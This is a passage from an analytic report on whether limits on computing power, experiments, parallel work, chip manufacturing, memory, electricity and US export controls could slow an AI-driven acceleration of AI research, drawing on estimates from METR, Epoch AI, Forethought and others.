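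With ten times the labour, the pace is 2.8 if the ceiling is 32 and 3.2 if there is no ceiling. The difference is small, so present-day measurements are little help in estimating the ceiling. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought takes a similar view of METR's findings at Anthropic. He argues that they count against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. They do not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

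Forethought says that *a* matters less than *r* and sets it to 0.5 throughout, but the ceiling is very sensitive to *a*. With *r* = −0.2, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, and lowering it to 0.3 raises the ceiling above 400, so a quoted ceiling means little without the values of both *a* and *r*.

How researchers spend their time can help show what the elasticity is. Kwa's note for METR applies the same kind of function to code and other research, for researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. If the elasticity were 0.5, coding would be about 23 times as fast and would now take up only 17% of their time. If the elasticity were 2, coding would be about five times as fast and would take up 83% of their time. The overall gain would be similar, at 2.75 times with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 times with an elasticity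 of 2. Anthropic could narrow down the elasticity by publishing how its researchers divide their day.

### How much more labour it takes to double progress

In November 2026, Cotra used the Cobb-Douglas function to estimate, in three steps, how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if the company's models are improving twice as fast.

A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is how much a developer gets from each unit of compute. The growth rate of the product is the sum of the two growth rates, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast as before to double the combined rate. Cotra estimates that it has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

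Finding better software takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and that the supply of chips has not sped up. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the gain needed from AI is about tenfold.

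The first step is to calculate how much faster software must improve to double the overall rate of progress. This depends on how much of past progress came from software. Davidson assumes half in *Speed-up calculator*, while Redwood Research estimates about two-thirds. If the share is half and the rest of progress continues at its current rate, software has to improve three times as fast, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If the share is two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.

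The second step is more sensitive. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponent on labour measures how much labour matters, and an exponent of 0.5 means equal importance. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much labour would have to rise to double overall progress, before the easy ideas start to run out.

| Share of progress from software | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
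|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| Half | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |

With its preferred numbers, Redwood Research calculates that doubling progress would take a gain of about 5.3 times, and it understands that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about 8 times. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview says that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean a gain of about 40 times and is very sceptical of the claim. The value in the lower right corner of the table is close to 40, but Anthropic has not published its reasoning.

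A ceiling would further raise the amount of labour needed. Suppose software has to improve three times as fast and the two inputs have equal weight. Labour must then increase 9-fold under Cobb-Douglas, 12-fold if r is −0.2, and 42-fold if r is −0.5. If r is −1, no amount of labour is enough.

The third step depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose that keeping up the old pace required total research effort to grow by 50% a year, and that software now improves 2.5 times as fast. The labour needed would start at about 6 times the old amount and rise to about 11 times after six months and 21 times after a year. If effort had to grow by only 20% a year, the labour needed after six months would be about 8 times the old amount. Cotra's tenfold figure is reasonable, but a few months' difference in timing or a different growth rate could easily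 change it by half.

The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the result of Cotra's second step falls to between 4 and 6. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is still a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

The same formulas can test the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. With Cotra's equal exponents and software accounting for half of progress, twelve times the labour would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, close to what METR measured. With Redwood Research's numbers, it would be about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. Both results would be lower if new ideas became harder to find. The staff reports and METR's measurement are therefore compatible, but only if computing power already greatly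 limits what the extra labour can achieve.

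## Testing ideas: computing power and waiting time

Researchers cannot reliably predict from theory which changes to a model's design or training will improve it, so they train one model with the change and one without, and compare them. These tests need chips and take time, however fast AI writes the code. How much a fixed stock of chips slows progress depends on how much AI researchers can learn from fewer, smaller or shorter tests.

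### Why small tests can mislead

Researchers who try an idea on a small model hope that the gain will carry over to a large one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better pre-training methods have raised software efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over three years, these rates compound to about 3.4-fold for small models and nearly 16-fold for the largest, so someone who tested only small models would have missed most of the improvement at frontier scale.

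Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which a better method brings no benefit until the developer has enough training compute to use it. Millions of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could then find excellent methods but be unable to use or even confirm them. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

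### Getting more tests out of the same chips

AI labour can choose ideas more carefully, design tests that each provide more information, and stop hopeless runs early. Suppose a team tests ten ideas, each with a ten-day run on one machine, and eight of them look hopeless after two days. Stopping those eight cuts the total from 100 machine-days to 36, so the team can test almost three times as many ideas on the same machines. The two promising ideas still take ten days each to test, and a team that stops runs too early will discard ideas that only show good results late in a run.

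AI can also reduce the chip time each run needs, though some of these savings soon reach a limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Other parts of the software have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

METR tested how quickly such savings run out with NanoGPT, a small language model whose training people compete to speed up. Human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of where the limit is.

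More efficient software also allows more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs keep growing, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can never run more experiments of that size.

### Two readings of the same spending

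Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views with data they collected on wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, it must be fairly easy to substitute one for the other. The first model gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. An elasticity above 1 implies that limited computing power does not put a ceiling on the pace of AI development.

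The second model uses the number of experiments near frontier scale instead of raw computing power. It gives an elasticity of about −0.1, which is not statistically different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these experiments.

In both models, wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' spending. In the first model, the companies were buying units of computing power, which were getting cheaper. Their shift in spending towards computing power suggests that it could do some of the employees' work. In the second model, they were buying frontier-scale experiments, whose price rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. The companies spent a growing share on these experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

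Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That ratio looks far too low compared with Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI, but only a change in the ratio over time would distort the results. A constant ratio also implies that every company had enough compute to run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so the second model has no variation in the input whose effect it is meant to estimate. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second model's estimate "could be badly wrong".

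The first result is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to about 1.5, with a wide margin of error. Pricing computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, which is low enough to imply a ceiling again, although Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar.

An elasticity of zero is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI probably caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress. Unless Anthropic also became able to run frontier-scale experiments much faster, labour must have replaced some of them. It could do so, for example, by predicting large-scale results from smaller tests. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, the computing power for one frontier run is enough for a thousand experiments. An AI that could learn as much from runs at a ten-thousandth of frontier size could do ten thousand of them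 with the same computing power. The second model assumes that AI never becomes better than people at making these predictions.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more chips, often use estimates from other industries. Epoch AI has cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to labour and computing power in AI development, and the two had equal weight, it would cap software progress at about six times today's pace.

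Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks such figures are a weak guide to AI research. Estimates over long periods tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The estimates also cover adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. They have several routes to better software and need only one that does not depend heavily on chips.

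Davidson thinks it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below thirty times. Davidson reached this judgement by working through what abundant AI labour could do and by talking to researchers, so a sceptic can accept a lower ceiling, which Davidson acknowledges is a workable reply.

Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Software progress did not slow down, which is partial evidence that having fewer of these experiments does not necessarily hold it back. Companies also hired many more researchers, but extra researchers can make up for missing experiments only if labour can partly replace experiments.

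The standard formula also gives absurd results for a world with researchers but almost no computers. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, cutting the stock of chips to a ten-thousandth would limit software progress to 0.3% of today's pace, even with unlimited geniuses. Yet the computing power in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 10,000-fold every six years, and software improved steadily throughout. Sceptics can answer that early models were small, so frontier experiments needed little computing power, and that good ideas were easier to find. An elasticity well above 1 gives the opposite absurd result. With Whitfill and Wu's 2.6, researchers with no chips at all would still make progress at about a third of today's pace.

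The formula therefore fails far from the conditions in which economists tested it. Davidson notes that the ratio of labour to capital in those studies often varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. This weakens the sceptics' argument for a low ceiling and Davidson's projections equally, because both use the same formula.

Those projections are the basis for the claim that computing power will not stop the early stages. Davidson considers the difference between an elasticity of 0.83 and one of 1 fairly unimportant until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With 1,000 times the labour, however, the pace would be about 10 times today's at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at an elasticity of 1. Progress would be very fast either way, but a threefold difference matters to anyone trying to prepare. With 100,000 times the labour,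 the pace would be 20 times or 316 times today's. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year despite the limits on computing power.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They describe a loop in which better software makes a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better software. By their figures, raising software efficiency by about 15% adds one point to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that point lets the company do 15% more research, the next point comes just as quickly. If it lets the company do more than that, each point comes sooner than the last, and if less, progress slows unless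 the company adds chips or people.

One estimate of the true gain per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero at the start of the period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

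Even 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole, because the fourfold figure measures people's output, not total research effort. If labour and computing power count equally, total effort only doubled, which is about 4% per point. But the average over a year or more may hide a recent rise. The gain reported by Anthropic staff later rose from fourfold to about twelvefold. If the models gained fewer than about seven points in that time, the reported benefit per point was above the threshold, although it would also have to be reduced to account for computing power.

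The threshold may also have risen. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and software efficiency both triple each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software efficiency is not, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold for the loop is above 15% a point.

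In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, wrote that shortages of data, chips or experiments might cause an acceleration to fade. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He draws on the same model, in which the simple figures leave a gap of less than twofold, or about 3.5-fold if labour counts as half of research effort. Naam's larger gap requires more pessimistic inputs, but these figures also imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

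Naam's other arguments, as summarised in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), are that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should produce a smaller speedup than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress had accelerated, but METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared six weeks later, is strong evidence against this. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it costs more than the one before. Their sceptical argument is consistent with METR's findings, because a company can go faster for a while by spending more.

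### Work that has to wait its turn

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. Each step of a training run depends on the result of the previous one, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but can shorten each one only so far. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. Faster chips or better software can reduce it, but someone has to develop them first.

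Dividing up the thinking is also hard. Doubling the number of identical factories doubles output, but doubling the number of research teams doesn't double discoveries if they find the same algorithm. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Copies of one model also tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

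Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, and calls the tools that raise this limit parallelization technology. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

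AIs doing research can start with identical knowledge and share code and notes without years of training, so replacing human researchers with them could raise the limit a great deal in one jump. Trammell claims only that hardly anyone has measured the limit, not that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

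The time each round of the AI development loop takes also limits progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that progress cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building and training each generation of model takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year. Each could still be a much bigger step than the last, so growth could be faster than exponential and extremely disruptive without becoming infinite.

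A company with more money can run more tests at once, but it must still wait ten days for the result of a ten-day run. Choosing tests better and training models more efficiently may help within weeks or months, while expanding the supply of chips takes much longer.

### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will take over AI research, partly because they forecast different events.

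| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa's model at METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert |
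| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same event, and a median of 2040 for full automation |

Kwa's forecast is in METR's notes, and Cunningham and colleagues include Clark's in the evidence they collect. The AI Futures Project's forecast comes from its November timelines update and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, debated Erdil in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They agreed that 20% and 50% are not very far apart, and that either is high enough to require serious planning.

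Recent evidence increasingly supports the AI Futures Project's view. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The remaining 74% may be harder to automate.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from very weak to exceptional in a few years, because both fields have checkable measures of success. Patel's example is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Such measures make research easier to automate, but they don't reduce the time or computing power each test needs. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger against the view that AI research is limited by AI's lack of judgement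 than against the view that it is limited by a shortage of chips.

The pace of progress alone cannot settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Other observations would favour one side more clearly:

- For the AI Futures Project, the most telling sign would be a company whose models improve ever faster while its experiment compute grows no faster than before, with less and less human direction. Its forecast will also face its test first, by the end of 2027.
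- Erdil's later date would look better if AI kept taking over more of the work but the pace of progress stayed near its present level for a year or two, or if models remained poor at choosing what to work on.
- For Naam, the key number is how much each new model adds to research. If the gain per index point stays well below the threshold even with the latest internal models, the loop is too weak to sustain itself.
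- Davidson's view would gain support if small, cheap tests predicted frontier results more and more accurately. If companies instead kept finding that promising ideas failed at full scale, Whitfill and Wu's second model would look closer to the truth.

Experiments could answer some of this sooner. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes the wide disagreement among experts to a lack of experimental evidence. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the extra people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. To test the limits on dividing work, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the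 same problem and the same amount of time, and finding the group size at which new agents mostly repeat what others have done.

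## Adding chips, data centres and electricity

A single company can often get more chips quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a developer can rent up to a few thousand almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. But that leaves fewer chips for other companies. For the whole industry to have more, manufacturers have to expand their factories and make more chips, and companies have to build data centres and supply them with electricity.

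### From the chip factory to the power supply

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which quickly feed it data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Adding capacity to an existing factory takes about two years. The machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers must then install them and raise the share of chips that work. Building a new factory takes four to five years, including permits.

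Production is much quicker. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. Packaging, which joins the processors to their memory, happens about eight weeks before shipment. Processors and memory can be made at the same time on separate production lines, but both must be ready before packaging.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about 2.1 years. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. Build times for individual sites range from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction visibly begins, so its figure leaves out earlier planning and negotiation. It also assumes that workers need about 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the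 interior, install the chips and connect the network.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years, but Epoch AI chose the low end because demand from AI may reduce some of the usual delays. A data centre that draws its electricity from the grid instead needs a connection, and the wait depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has.

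### A 39-month project with six months of design

Work on the factory, the buildings and the power supply can go on at the same time. Suppose a company plans a gigawatt site that needs extra factory capacity for its chips. It spends six months on design and planning, then starts everything else as early as it can. The six months are an assumption, and the other times follow Epoch AI's estimates.

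| Step | Months needed | Has to wait for | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 6 | nothing | 6 |
| Add machines to a chip factory | 24 | design | 30 |
| Make and package the chips | 4 | the extra machines | 34 |
| Put up the buildings | 20 | design | 26 |
| Build a power plant | 30 | design | 36 |
| Install the chips and start up | 5 | buildings and chips, then power | 39 |

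If AI makes design and planning ten times as fast, the project takes 33.6 months instead of 39, a speedup of 1.16. Making them instant would save only about 18 more days. If the chips need a new factory that takes four and a half years, the project takes 69 months without the speedup, and designing and planning ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.08 times as fast.

Constructing the buildings five months faster would not open the site any sooner, because they already stand empty for eight months until the chips arrive. The power plant has three months to spare, so a six-month delay to the plant would delay the site by only three. This example simplifies real projects, in which companies open large sites one building at a time and TSMC orders machines for many customers without waiting for any one of them to finish a design.

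### Where AI can save time

AI can save more time by choosing a better plan than by drawing up the same plan faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) followed 138 American projects due to open in 2025 and found that the median build time had fallen by five months. Very large sites went up at least as fast as smaller ones. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures. Meta, for example, installed chips in climate-controlled tents before the concrete walls had set. SynMax does not attribute the improvement to AI, but AI planners could help with such choices.

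Better chip designs can also substitute for factory capacity. A design that gets 20% more computing out of each silicon wafer adds as much computing capacity as making the factory 20% larger, without the wait for new machines. Each new version still needs about four months in production before customers can use it.

The quickest gains come from chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and found that the chips reached about 65% of their maximum calculating speed and 30% of their maximum memory speed. Perfect software could therefore raise calculating speed by about half and roughly triple memory speed, although the memory figure also includes time that chips spend exchanging data. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, raises total output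 by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but most big providers probably already use it.

Unlimited AI labour would do little for the other steps, because ASML would still have to build its machines and concrete would still have to set. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that robots might speed up construction, but called this very speculative. AI can prepare a permit application in hours, but an official still has to decide on it. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects these reviews to matter less under the current government. Local politics can also stop a project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* describes a ban on further data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and local opposition to a site in Michigan.

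### Computing power and the capacity to run agents

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Because chips are improving, each dollar buys about 49% more computing power every year, so spending on chips has to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to sustain the current rate.

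The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than plain computing capacity, which is the number of calculations that chips can do per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that agent capacity had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all the chips in the world's stock. They differ because the agent figure also takes into account the chips' memory and how fast they exchange data.

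Memory matters so much because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, along with stored results for the conversation so far. In Epoch AI's example, the open model Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Its weights take up about 500 gigabytes, and one reading of them can serve every user on the rack. Each user also has separate stored results, which take up about 0.28 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and, at the same rate, about 4.5 gigabytes for an agent working with 128,000. With a hundred such agents on the rack, the chips have to read about 450 gigabytes of stored results, almost as much as the weights.

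Newer chips have improved most in memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its older H200. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says long agent sessions fill the memory and force operators to move stored results between machines, so faster links also help.

The size of the gap depends on how one models the work. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the capacity to serve a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests. It reasoned that calculation would eventually become the limit, because memory speed was growing faster than calculating speed. If that is right, the 4.6-fold pace will probably slow. Demand is growing faster than supply on any of these estimates. The number of tokens that AI companies process has risen about tenfold a year, though nobody outside the companies knows how many come from large models.

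### Shortages of memory and grid connections

The scarcest part of an AI chip has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and memory became the bottleneck. By May 2026 all three big suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out. Advanced processors may be the next bottleneck. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the supply in 2025, so they could still get more by outbidding phone makers, but AI's share is rising.

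The shortage now extends to ordinary memory. The research firm IDC expects supply to stay limited through 2027 and ease only in the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and almost 13% in 2027, mainly because of the memory shortage. AI companies can therefore still buy more memory, but largely by taking it from makers of phones and computers.

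Other forecasts range widely. The consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). The memory maker Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than 2026 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of its competitor SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Memory makers benefit when worried customers sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But Micron had already committed more than 75% of its 2027 output by October, and IDC, which sells no memory, also expects no relief in 2027.

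Money cannot end the shortage quickly. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the ASML machines, but the lines take time to build. Micron says that new factories don't add much to supply until a few quarters after they produce their first chips. Manufacturers also have to guess demand far ahead. If spending on AI chips keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, a factory expansion that takes two years has to serve a market almost three times as large as today's, and a manufacturer that plans for a doubling will build too little.

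Electricity shortages are more local than general. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity. But *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), Asianet Newsable's report on the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. The agency also lists shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging among the limits on growth, so TSMC's expansion has apparently not ended the packaging shortage.

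Many announced projects will miss their opening dates. Almost 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, were scheduled to open in 2026. In April, SynMax judged that about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, were likely to open that year.

### Whether longer lead times have slowed growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this kind of delay would soon slow the growth of computing power. It said that investors increase spending in steps and wait to see the returns on each step before paying for the next. It also said that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time, because the company first needs new data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected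 the delays to push this back to about 2035.

With a constant lead time of two years, each year's deliveries can still be 2.5 times the previous year's if customers order early enough. The argument therefore depends on lead times getting longer and on investors waiting.

So far investors have not waited. OpenAI plans to triple its computing budget in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

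Data centres have not taken longer to build as they have grown. The 2.1 years for a gigawatt site is near the bottom of Epoch AI's earlier estimate of two to three years. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. The largest site in September 2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and the largest in November 2026 had the equivalent of 1.5 million. The record therefore doubled about every seven months, with no sign of a slowdown.

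The evidence on total supply is less clear. Growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold before Epoch AI made its argument, so that fall does not support it. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant, and some customers may be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. SynMax's figures fit the argument better, because they imply that American data centres of all kinds will add about 10 gigawatts in 2026, compared with roughly 11 gigawatts in 2025. Newer chips do more with each watt, so computing power can grow without using more electricity, but only as fast as the chips improve.

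The longest delays in the argument haven't been tested yet, because they begin when one company needs about $300 billion of computing power and existing chip factories are no longer enough. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. The memory shortage may be an early case of the same problem, since it affects the whole industry and the remedy is to build new factories.

If Hyperion, an announced site, holds the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100 equivalents, the record will have doubled only about every eleven months from November 2026. A company could still beat Hyperion with a site it has not yet started, but it would have to build very fast. The developers of Colossus 2, the current record holder, aimed to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

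## Getting chips under export controls

A Chinese developer that can afford a large data centre may still lack permission to fill it with the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and since November 2026 it has also restricted what Chinese companies can rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Anyone who exports a covered chip to a restricted destination, or later sends that chip on, needs a licence from BIS. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because their designers and manufacturers use American technology.

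### Which chips need a licence

BIS mainly judges chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP, and the newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

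A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need one if they have high performance per square millimetre of silicon. Otherwise a buyer could link many small chips to do the work of a few large ones.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes the first version, which BIS issued on 7 October 2022. The only AI chips this version covered were those that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. It also restricted supplies for advanced chipmaking in China. A year later BIS dropped the test for link speed and added the one for density. In December 2024 it tightened the limits on China's own chip industry by restricting high-bandwidth memory and, according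 to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, adding 140 organisations involved in making advanced chips to its list of restricted buyers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world and covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for China, and it now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, which includes the H200 but not the B200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that this policy is hard to enforce and gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

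### Renting chips in other countries

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia, send its data there and download the finished model, without any chip entering China. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such remote access the path of least resistance for companies that cannot import chips. BIS (2026) issued a new rule in November to close this route. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

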